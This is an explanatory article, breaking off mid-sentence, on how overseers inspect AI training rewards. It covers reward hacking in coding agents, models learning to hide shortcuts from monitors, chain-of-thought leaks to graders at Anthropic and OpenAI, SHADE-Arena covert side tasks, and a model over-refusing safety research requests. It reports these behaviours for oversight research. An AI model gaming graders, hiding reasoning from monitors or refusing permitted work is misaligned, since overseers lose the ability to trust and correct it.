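# Measuring what an AI system is trained to do: direct inspection and indirect evidence

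## Training signals and the two questions an overseer asks

The training signal of an AI model is everything that determines how training changes it: the data, the formulas that score its output, the programs and people that give rewards, and the weights used to combine their scores. Developers choose this signal, and it strongly influences how the finished system behaves. An overseer, inside or outside the company, therefore needs to ask what the signal rewards and whether those rewards match what people want from the system. An overseer can answer the first question completely without being able to answer the second.

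### How developers train a model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and compare each prediction with the token that comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If that probability is 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; if it is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) calls this objective predictive rather than normative, because it teaches the model which text is likely but not which behaviour is appropriate.

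Developers usually train the model next on demonstrations of good answers, and then on preferences. People, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Commonly, a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues object that this reduces many reasons to a single number. A judge may have preferred an answer because it was truer, or only because it was shorter or more polite.

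Reinforcement learning with automatic graders doesn't need a human to judge each answer. Each attempt the model makes at a task is an episode, and the full record of what it wrote and did during the attempt is a trajectory. A grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the trajectory, and that score is the reward. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable. Cursor, which sells a code editor, used this method to train its coding model. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team took an existing model with 1.04 trillion parameters and continued its next-token training on mostly code. The team then had the model attempt each of many programming problems several times and updated it according to how good the solutions were.

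### A coding agent and its reward

Suppose a company trains a coding agent in this way. In each episode the agent receives a software project and a bug report, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, two graders score the result. One runs a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, which the agent could not see while it worked. The other is a language model that reads the change and grades its style from 0 to 1. With T for the tests (1 if all pass, otherwise 0) and S for style, the reward is

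R = 0.8 × T + 0.2 × S

Real rewards look much like this. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a set of tools, now being retired, that let a customer define several graders, which can be code or language models, and write a formula that combines their scores. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team produces hidden tests in bulk for Alibaba's Qwen models. Their software takes a bug fix from the code-hosting site GitHub, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and returns the project to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

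Say the agent finds a faulty date conversion, rewrites four lines and stops. All the hidden tests pass, and the style grader gives 0.7. The reward for that trajectory is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. On its own the number does little. In the kind of training that Cursor uses, what counts is how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same problem:

| Attempt | Tests (T) | Style (S) | Reward (R) | Reward minus group average |
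|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | +0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.43 |

Attempts A and B become more probable, and C and D become less probable. Training favors ugly code that passes the tests over elegant code that fails them, as one would expect from the weights.

An overseer who knows only the weights, 0.8 and 0.2, can't tell how strongly each part of the reward pushes the model, because some training algorithms also divide the last column by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. In the table that is about 0.39, so attempt A ends up with +1.05. Now take an easier problem on which all four attempts pass, three with a style score of 0.70 and one with 0.75. The rewards are 0.94 three times and 0.95 once, so the standard deviation is tiny, and after the division the slightly tidier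 attempt gets +1.73. A style difference worth one hundredth of a point now pushes the model harder than passing the tests did on the other problem. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor leaves the division out because it magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

### Four senses of "objective"

An AI system's "objective" can mean any of four things. The *intended objective* is what the developer or the public wants the system to achieve. For the coding agent, that is software that works for its users and that other engineers can maintain. The *stated objective* is what the developer says in documents or filings that it trains the system for, perhaps "correct, readable code". The *implemented objective* is what the training signal rewards in the run as executed. Here, that is passing these particular tests and scoring high with this particular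 style grader. The *learned objective* is what the trained model tends to pursue.

Any two of these can differ. A company may want something that it does not state. Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests, so it subtracts a penalty for long attempts from the reward, and it has published the formula. If a company kept such a penalty secret, its public description would leave out part of its intended objective. Omissions can also be unintentional. The Qwen Team observe that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they forgot.

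Many routine engineering details separate the stated objective from the implemented one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short teaching script for a unit-test reward. The script returns 1.0 if all the tests pass and 0.0 if any fail or if they take longer than three seconds, so a correct program that needs four seconds gets the same reward as a broken one. In OpenAI's system, a Python grader that crashes returns a grade of 0, so a bug in the grader looks like a bad answer from the model. Few companies would mention either detail in a public description of what they train for, but both change what the model learns.

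Researchers have documented the gap between the intended and the implemented objective most thoroughly for code. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on generating programming tasks for training, cites one study in which a larger set of tests exposed faulty programs that the original tests had missed. It cites another that found wrong repairs passing the tests of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real software bugs. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Some of the tasks that the Qwen Team inspected had tests that required a typo in the output.

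If the coding agent earned full reward mostly by repairing bugs and occasionally by finding the official repair online, several dispositions would fit that record, and the reward code does not determine which one the model learns. The learned objective can therefore differ from the implemented one. It can be closer to the intended objective than the implemented one is, if the agent never finds the loophole. It can also surprise people who relied on the stated objective. Cursor rewarded good coding style, among other things, but during training its model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times to use only the terminal. The team added rewards to discourage these habits as it noticed them.

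Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the same problem into three steps: a person has to identify her goals, convey them to the AI system, and rely on the system to translate them into the right actions. For a trained model, the second step can fail in two ways. The reward code may misstate the goal, and the model may learn something other than what the code rewards. An overseer who finds a misbehaving agent needs to know which of these happened, because correcting the reward code fixes only the first.

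### Direct and proxy measurement

*Direct measurement* means observing the quantity itself, while *proxy measurement* means observing something else and inferring the quantity from it. Whether a measurement is direct depends on the question.

An overseer can find out directly what the signal rewards by reading the reward code, the tests, the style grader's instructions and the training algorithm's settings, and confirming that the actual run used them. Reading the company's documentation is a proxy, as is probing the finished agent to infer what was rewarded. The overseer can find out directly whether the reward tracks the aim by checking whether the bug stays fixed for the person who reported it and whether a colleague can later change the code without breaking it. A second set of tests or an expert's rating is a proxy for these checks. OpenAI recommends this kind of proxy check against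 what it calls grader hacking, because a model that has learned to exploit a grader will score well with that grader and badly with human experts.

The Qwen Team hold that human intent "cannot be measured directly" and that every test or judge only approximates it. That seems right for intent as a whole, but parts of it can be observed. For example, someone can check whether a program still crashes, even if nobody can list everything the user hoped for. It is harder to find a general method for measuring how well a technical objective matches a human goal. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lists such "metrics for metrics" among the problems that still need new technical work.

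An experiment by the Qwen Team shows how far the answers to the two questions can differ. The team trained a coding model with a monitor that searched each trajectory for shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair, and penalised them. They then compared it with an unmonitored version on three variants of SWE-bench. On average, the unmonitored model passed the tests on about 69% of attempts and the monitored model on about 61%, so monitoring seemed to have made the model worse. But attempts flagged by the monitor accounted for 28.6 points of the unmonitored model's pass rate and only 0.6 points of the monitored model's. Without those attempts, the unmonitored model's rate falls to 40.2% and the monitored model's to 60.5%. These corrected rates are a better proxy than the raw ones, but they still call for some caution, because the same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and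 counted them afterwards. A model that had merely learned to hide shortcuts from the monitor would appear not to use them.

A proxy can be a better training reward than a more direct measure of correctness. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a model that produces a program by repeatedly refining a corrupted draft, on several rewards. One was based on running the program against tests. Another scored the program without running it, using Pylint, a tool that looks for likely defects and poor style in the text of the code. Training on the Pylint reward led to a score of 67.1 on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, compared with 53.9 for the test reward. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the difference was only 15.5 to 14.9. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that nearly every attempt at hard problems failed the tests, so the test reward hardly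 varied and provided little training signal. A second model gained less from switching to Pylint. For an overseer, evidence that a score measures correctness faithfully is therefore only weak evidence that it teaches correctness well, and vice versa.

### Proximal and distal objectives

A *proximal objective* is one that graders score on the system's own actions or their immediate results, such as passing the hidden tests. A *distal objective* concerns results that come later or further away, such as keeping the software cheap to maintain for a year or the long-term welfare of its users.

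It is tempting to run this distinction together with the previous one, and to think of near things as the ones that can be measured directly and remote things as the ones that need a proxy. The coding agent shows that all four combinations occur:

| | Direct measurement | Proxy measurement |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximal objective** | The change passes the hidden tests: run them and record the result | The change is readable to the team today: take the style grader's score in place of asking the team |
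| **Distal objective** | The code stays cheap to maintain for a year: log the hours that engineers spend on it in that year | The code stays cheap to maintain for a year: predict the hours from the style score on the day of the change |

The style score appears in both cells on the right, and it might be a decent guide to readability today but a poor one to next year's costs. The distal objective can also be measured directly, but the result arrives a year later, and a training run needs a reward by the end of the episode. Distance doesn't make it harder to find out what the signal rewards. If the company rewarded only changes that nobody had reversed after ninety days, an overseer could read that rule directly from the code.

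These terms are not standard, and neighbouring fields use similar words for other things. The philosophical literature on meaningful human control, which asks when an automated system counts as being under people's control, also uses "proximal" and "distal". *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges human reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is proximal. Her plan to get home safely is more distal. The laws and norms of a society are more distal still, and their typical holders are governments rather than drivers. The paper discusses a fatal crash in 2016 of a Tesla driving on its "autopilot". The car was built to respond to the driver's steering and braking, and so to his proximal reasons, but it could not act on his wish to arrive alive once he had stopped paying attention.

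In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents. They imagine an agent that manages a professor's correspondence and declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on her students, which she would never have approved. A coding agent could similarly make a hundred small changes that each pass their tests but together leave the code tangled. This literature sorts people's reasons, whereas a proximal or distal objective in training is a target that someone might score.

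Korinek and Balwit use "direct" in another way. In their terms, a system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. It succeeds, and political polarisation rises sharply. Their distinction concerns whose goals count, not how anyone measures them or how soon the effects arrive. For example, a coding agent that writes a program to flood a stranger's website at its operator's request serves the operator and harms a third party within seconds.

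### Three kinds of overseer

The developer's own staff are best placed to learn what the training signal rewards, because they have access to the reward code, the graders' instructions and every trajectory. But a training run produces far more trajectories than anyone can read, and the Qwen Team relied on an automated reviewer to search samples of their own model's trajectories for new shortcuts.

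*Outside auditors and regulators* usually see only what the developer gives them or what the law entitles them to demand, often documents and the ability to question the finished model. Shen and colleagues examined two checklists for governments that buy AI systems. One, from the World Economic Forum, suggests asking the supplier what data it trained on and whether it used supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. For the coding agent, the truthful answer "reinforcement learning" would be a stated objective with little detail, because it would leave out the tests, the style grader and the weights. Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage in judging whether the reward tracks the aim. A regulator who can collect failure reports from many companies that use the agent may know more about its distal effects than the people who trained it.

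*Other states* typically have the least evidence and the most reason to doubt what the developer tells them. They rely on published papers, company releases, and anything learned through intelligence services or an agreed inspection. If the company publishes the model's parameters, a foreign government can run the model as often as it likes. But the parameters do not include the reward code, so the government would have to infer the reward from the model's behaviour, and Shen and colleagues note that behaviour alone does not identify a unique reward.

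## Checking what the reward is computed from during training

Even a developer's own staff can misread what a training run rewards if they check only the reward code and the graders' instructions. The instructions specify what a grader should judge, but other software determines which text it receives. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI each disclosed that they had unintentionally given some of their graders a model's chain of thought (CoT), the private reasoning it writes before it answers.

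### From a list of graders to a test of the reward

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a task together with its files, tools and graders. A large training run uses many environments, often from separate teams, so an inspection should start by listing them, along with the graders that score each one, the graders' weights, and the share of episodes each environment supplies.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company examines its environments before training starts. Staff look for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) and for instructions that don't match what is rewarded. They found and fixed many problems this way. They haven't measured how much the search misses, but the model's behaviour in training showed that some faulty environments had got through. A separate check asked whether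 any environment rewarded pursuing goals far beyond the task, and whether gaining power or resources would help the model score. No environment rated highly on either, and staff who read the highest-rated ones found nothing worrying.

The list should also cover code that the environments share. While training a coding agent to make test suites pass, OpenAI found two reward hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. When a hack works in almost every environment, the cause may well be something they share, and a reviewer who checks the environments one at a time could repeatedly miss it.

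The next step is to log the exact input that each grader receives. In the coding agent example from the previous section, the style grader is a language model that reads the finished change. Suppose the engineer who assembles its prompt includes the whole trajectory for convenience. The instructions still ask for a style grade and the weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, so only the log shows that the grader also receives the agent's reasoning, abandoned attempts and remarks about the tests. If a grader is an ordinary program, the log should contain the values passed to it.

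Someone then has to read a sample of the log. The AI safety group Redwood Research suggests auditing 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This works only if the reader knows that the model's reasoning should not be in that input. An engineer looking for crashes and badly formatted files could read 100 complete trajectories, reasoning included, and notice nothing odd.

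The log shows what a grader could see, but not whether it affected the reward. Redwood Research proposes a test for this that developers can run at scale. They take random trajectories, change only the reasoning, and check whether the reward changes. In the coding example, attempt A passed its tests, got 0.7 for style and received a reward of 0.94. An inspector replaces its reasoning with a different text and scores it again. The tests still pass because the code is the same, but the style grade falls to 0.6 and the reward to 0.92.

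If the style grader always gave the same grade to the same input, that one drop would prove that reasoning affects the reward. Language models usually vary a little from one reading to the next, so the inspector has to compare averages. Suppose the grades for an identical input have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 gradings of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

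0.05 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.007

A true shift of 0.1 in the grade would stand out, but one of 0.01 would be hard to tell from noise. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many gradings. An unchanged reward is also weaker evidence than a changed one, because the grader may respond to something that the replacement left intact. The inspector should therefore repeat the test over many trajectories and with several kinds of replacement. The same test works for any other feature of a trajectory, such as its length or the comments in the code, but only if the inspector thinks to change it.

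### How Claude's reasoning reached its graders

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Developers do not compute the reward from the chain of thought because training a model on how its reasoning looks may make that reasoning an unreliable guide to what the model is doing.

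Anthropic does not train against monitors that read the chain of thought, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. In the first, which was deliberate or at least known, filters that could read the reasoning selected some of the earlier models' transcripts that went into its training data. In the second, a technical error let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

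It is less clear how much of those earlier models' training the error affected. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which is mainly about OpenAI, gives 8% for all three models, but Anthropic gave that figure for Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes later estimates that Anthropic published in August: 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The drop from 8% to 5.1% for Mythos Preview may partly reflect a difference in definition, since the August figures count only leaking episodes that Anthropic then trained on. Thezvi also reads these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone and had then found more. According to a news report on Webull, new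 controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

An earlier, separate error had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples in Opus 4.6's training, concentrated near the end of the run. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding it. Opus 4, an older model, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood Research guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It calls this wild speculation, but the guess is consistent with the fault appearing in three unrelated kinds of task. It also points out that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was never one of the company's top priorities.

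Anthropic's August document describes two faults in parts of the training signal other than the graders' inputs. thezvi quotes the company's account of the first, in which training conversations contained prewritten bad behaviour followed by an honest report of it. The model should have learned only from the report, but a bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1 in the loss, so it learned the bad behaviour as well. At that stage of training, it was roughly twice as likely to continue bad behaviour that had been started for it as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. Anthropic retrained from a point before the faulty data. In the second case, filters meant to remove certain transcripts from the training data had the wrong settings, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. To find these faults, a reviewer would have needed the loss weights applied in the run and the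 data that came out of the filters, because the conversations and the description of the filter would have looked correct.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* has since reported that the company paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built an automatic classifier to monitor those environments. Most training has resumed, but some environments will stay closed until a person has reviewed them.

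### How many inputs to read

Redwood Research's figure of 100 samples can be checked with a short calculation. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, a random sample misses it with probability 1 − p. All n independent samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.08 and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. The sample size for a 95% chance is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, this is about 3/p.

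| Share of episodes affected | Where the figure comes from | Chance that 100 samples catch it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August estimate | 99.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 94% | 110 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's target | 10% | about 3,000 |
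| 0.01% | The earlier fault in Opus 4.6 (upper limit) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood Research thinks a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the error when it first arose in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks enough to build a process that would have caught most such faults before training. The first estimate is reasonable for a fault that affects 8% of inputs, but it's too optimistic for Opus 4.6 if the August figure for that model is right, because someone who read 100 random inputs would probably have seen nothing wrong. Reading 1,500 inputs at a minute each takes 25 hours.

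Developers can find rare faults more efficiently by sampling from each environment than by sampling randomly from the whole run, because these faults occur in particular environments. If an environment leaks reasoning in every episode, one logged input from that environment reveals it, however small the environment's share of the run. By reading one input from each environment, a company with 1,000 environments could catch a fault of this kind that would take 30,000 readings to find by random sampling. To catch a fault that appears only at a certain stage of the run, developers also need to sample from each stage. Redwood Research suggests paying special attention to the stages that most influence the model, such as the end of training.

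The formula also assumes that readers recognise faults. If they recognise only half of them, p is effectively halved, and more samples make up the difference. But more samples do not help with a type of fault that readers never recognise. Anthropic ran into this problem with the automatic monitoring of its training episodes. When it tested a key component of the monitor on realistic reward hacks, the component flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. The misses included cases where the model did only the part of the task that would be graded, and one where it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. These resemble honest work more than most hacks do, and a hurried human reader might well miss them too.

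### Whether the exposure changed the reward

Showing a model's reasoning to a grader affects training only if the reasoning affects the reward, and people disagree about whether it did in Anthropic's case. Many tasks in the three affected areas have an outcome that a grader can check, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right total. Some people therefore think the graders didn't need the reasoning, and that the error was careless but harmless. Others argue that a language model often grades by general standards as well as the task itself, and would use those standards to give a lower score to a model that announced a plan to cheat. Even a grader told to judge only whether the task was complete might mark down such an announcement.

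Whether a model's reasoning affects its reward depends on the grader. A program that opens the spreadsheet and compares one cell with the correct total gives the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. But a program that searches the full transcript for the total could find it in the reasoning and give the reward even if the cell is empty, so a checkable answer doesn't guarantee that reasoning has no effect. Anthropic states that in some cases the graders with access to the reasoning included preference models, a kind of reward model, and that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning. So the tasks being checkable can't show that the exposure was harmless in all the affected episodes, though it may for most of them. The 8% figure combines the two kinds of grader, but a change-one-part test in each environment would separate them.

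Evidence from the finished model is harder to interpret. In April Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, which suggests that it was using words in their ordinary sense. But on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessor, which could explain some of the rise. The cleanest way to tell whether the exposure contributed is to train the model again without it and compare. By August, thezvi reports, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially reduced overseers' ability to monitor the model's reasoning, although it saw no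 sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

### OpenAI's search of its earlier runs

Redwood Research's post on Anthropic praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. Redwood had heard that OpenAI staff put a lot of effort into this, and had seen how openly o3, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote about its intentions to misbehave. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that the company had made the same sort of mistake. The favourable signs from o3 were evidence about a finished model and didn't show outsiders what information the graders in other runs received.

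OpenAI showed a draft of its disclosure to Redwood Research, which published a review. The graders were language models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm and offered two lines of evidence.

OpenAI first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two agreed about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different prompts, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can oversee a model by reading the model's reasoning, and found it fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for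 GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence, mainly because it rules out a large, easily measured effect. It estimates that the findings removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts start with noise in the comparison. If two blind graders with different prompts disagreed on, say, 3% of trajectories, the comparison couldn't rule out that access to the reasoning changes the verdict on a further 1%.

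An effect smaller than that could still matter if it were concentrated in the wrong place. Redwood Research imagines that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model mentions a goal of gaining power, and that the grader lowers its reward there and nowhere else. Over the run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not move. The share of all trajectories involved is

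1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 15 in every million. The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high for this case, though it is the right product for another case in its footnotes, where the grader's verdict changes on 1% of the affected trajectories.

The slip slightly weakens one of the review's arguments. Redwood Research argues that the run may have been so large that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it exceeds the training in almost any published study of how quickly such pressure makes reasoning less useful to monitors. It supposes a run of perhaps ten trillion tokens, of which that fraction is 1.5 billion tokens. With the corrected product, the scenario about goals involves 150 million tokens. That could still be a lot of training compared with published studies, but the margin is smaller, and outsiders can't settle the comparison because OpenAI keeps the size of the run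 secret.

OpenAI partly addressed the problem of scale by running experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. In all but one of them, the pressure reached more samples than it had in any of the released models. The features OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those features, but would like to see the same experiments on rarer and more worrying ones, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a bad intention, since training may change different features at different speeds. It estimates a chance of about 3% that the exposure led the released models to leave out such things. Redwood thinks that even then the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt at a damaging action, and that the greater loss would be early evidence of a problem with the model's goals.

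How convincing this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company edited its post to answer the reviewers' most important questions, but in places it still asserted that something was fine without explaining why. Redwood Research judges that the post looks very reasonable if one assumes the best about the missing information, but not at all convincing if one assumes that the company chose its evidence to reassure readers. Outsiders could in principle get stronger proof, but this would take different methods from a review of this kind.

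### Small pressures and inherited habits

Inspection is good at finding out whether a grader has access to something, but much worse at showing that a small influence is harmless. Redwood Research estimates that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its size and accumulates over training. If the part of the reward that depends on reasoning had a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the whole reward, training on 100 million trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 trajectories with a reward that depended only on reasoning. The simplest training algorithms would behave this way with small updates. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against the estimate, but adds that the companies' own teams probably know much more.

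An influence of that size would be hard to detect with a change-one-part test. In the coding example, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.39, and one ten-thousandth of that is roughly 0.00004. The style grader's noise is 0.01 after applying its weight of 0.2. An inspector would need to grade each version about half a million times for a shift of 0.00004 to reach even two standard errors. This is a good practical reason to bar graders from receiving the reasoning at all. Anyone with the log can check exactly whether that rule was followed, but checking a rule that allows the reasoning a negligible influence would require more precise measurements than anyone can make. Redwood Research suggests that companies at least publish the size of the influence, measured as the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard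 deviation of the reward over the run.

A set of training examples can also teach something that no single example contains. Anthropic found that a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. An imbalance between sets of training data about safety in agents had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. A reviewer who read the examples one by one could have approved them all. Staff confirmed the cause by showing that the features themselves changed how often the model refused, which is the change-one-part test applied to the prompt.

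Training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, even if no grader ever sees the reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidental exposures are not the main cause. It suspects that Claude doesn't strongly separate its reasoning from its answers, so training on the answers shapes both. If that is right, training could alter the reasoning even when the log of grader inputs contains none of it.

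Other habits come from earlier models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by its predecessors, which had themselves learned from older models' transcripts. Anthropic traces the chain back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of previous ones. Redwood Research thinks this inheritance, like the spillover from answers, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, so it warns companies and activists against focusing too much on the graders. To find the source of an inherited habit, a developer would have to check the training of each earlier model, including runs for which nobody logged what the graders received.

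## Examining a learned reward model

If a grader is a short program and a log shows what text it receives, anyone can read the code to see how it turns that text into a score. A reward model, by contrast, is usually a language model that developers have retrained to output one number for a prompt and a response. Anyone who has its parameters can run it on any text and see what reward that text would earn. But the scoring rule is spread across billions of parameters, and no line of code shows whether the model rewards accuracy, politeness or length. A language model that grades by written instructions is only a little easier to inspect, because people can read the instructions but not how the model applies them.

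### How preferences become scores

To learn from judges' choices, reward models typically rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and a positive strength e^r, and assumes that a response wins a comparison in proportion to its strength:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

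As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, in this case the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The probability it gives to A is the sigmoid of the difference, sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the judge chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. Training then widens the gap between the scores if the judge chose A and narrows it if the judge chose B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability of the judge's choice, which is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, so choices the model gave a low probability change it most. The loss doesn't include the judge's reasons, so if the chosen responses tend to be longer, a model can lower its loss by giving longer responses higher scores.

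The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, as does adding a different constant for each prompt. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score the same set of replies to one question. The average score was −30.4 on one model and 16.6 on another. That gap alone doesn't show what either model rewards. Doubling every score also leaves the order of responses unchanged, but it raises the predicted probability in the example from 0.69 to 0.83 and gives the reward more weight against the penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its starting point.

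### Two rewards that set the same objective

In tasks with several steps, rewards can differ in more confusing ways. Let a state be the situation at one step and a policy a rule for choosing actions. A discount rate γ makes a reward that arrives t steps later count for γ^t as much. Now assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

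R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As an example of potential-based shaping, suppose a coding agent's task has three states: the bug is open, the agent has found its cause, or the bug is fixed, which ends the episode. The original reward R is 1 for fixing the bug and 0 otherwise. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 for the "found" state and 0 for the other two.

| Move | R | Shaping term | R′ |
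|---|---|---|---|
| Open to found | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.45 | 0.45 |
| Found back to open | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Found to fixed | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Open straight to fixed | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

An agent that finds the cause and then fixes the bug gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under R and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 under R′. An agent that finds the cause and loses it again gets 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 under R′, so it gains nothing by repeating the two steps. In general, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the starting potential, which the agent can't influence, and a final term that is zero here. An auditor who read R′ without noticing this might conclude that the company values diagnosis almost as much as repair.

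Leaving out the deductions would change the objective. If the company paid 0.45 for each diagnosis and took nothing back, an agent could earn 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, by endlessly finding and losing the cause, but only 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35 by fixing the bug promptly. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best, and that any other added term will change them in some environment. When a model writes one response and stops, there is only one step, so shaping only adds a constant for each prompt. The preference loss also leaves this constant undetermined.

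### Measuring the distance between rewards

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. The difference between a reward and a thousand times that reward is large, though both set the same objective, while a tiny reward differs only slightly from its negative, which sets the opposite objective. Another method is to train a system on each reward and watch what it does. This takes a lot of computation, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that it can also mislead. If a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, a system trained on either reward goes to A. The error appears only when A becomes unavailable.

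Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes shaping first and compares afterwards. It replaces each reward with

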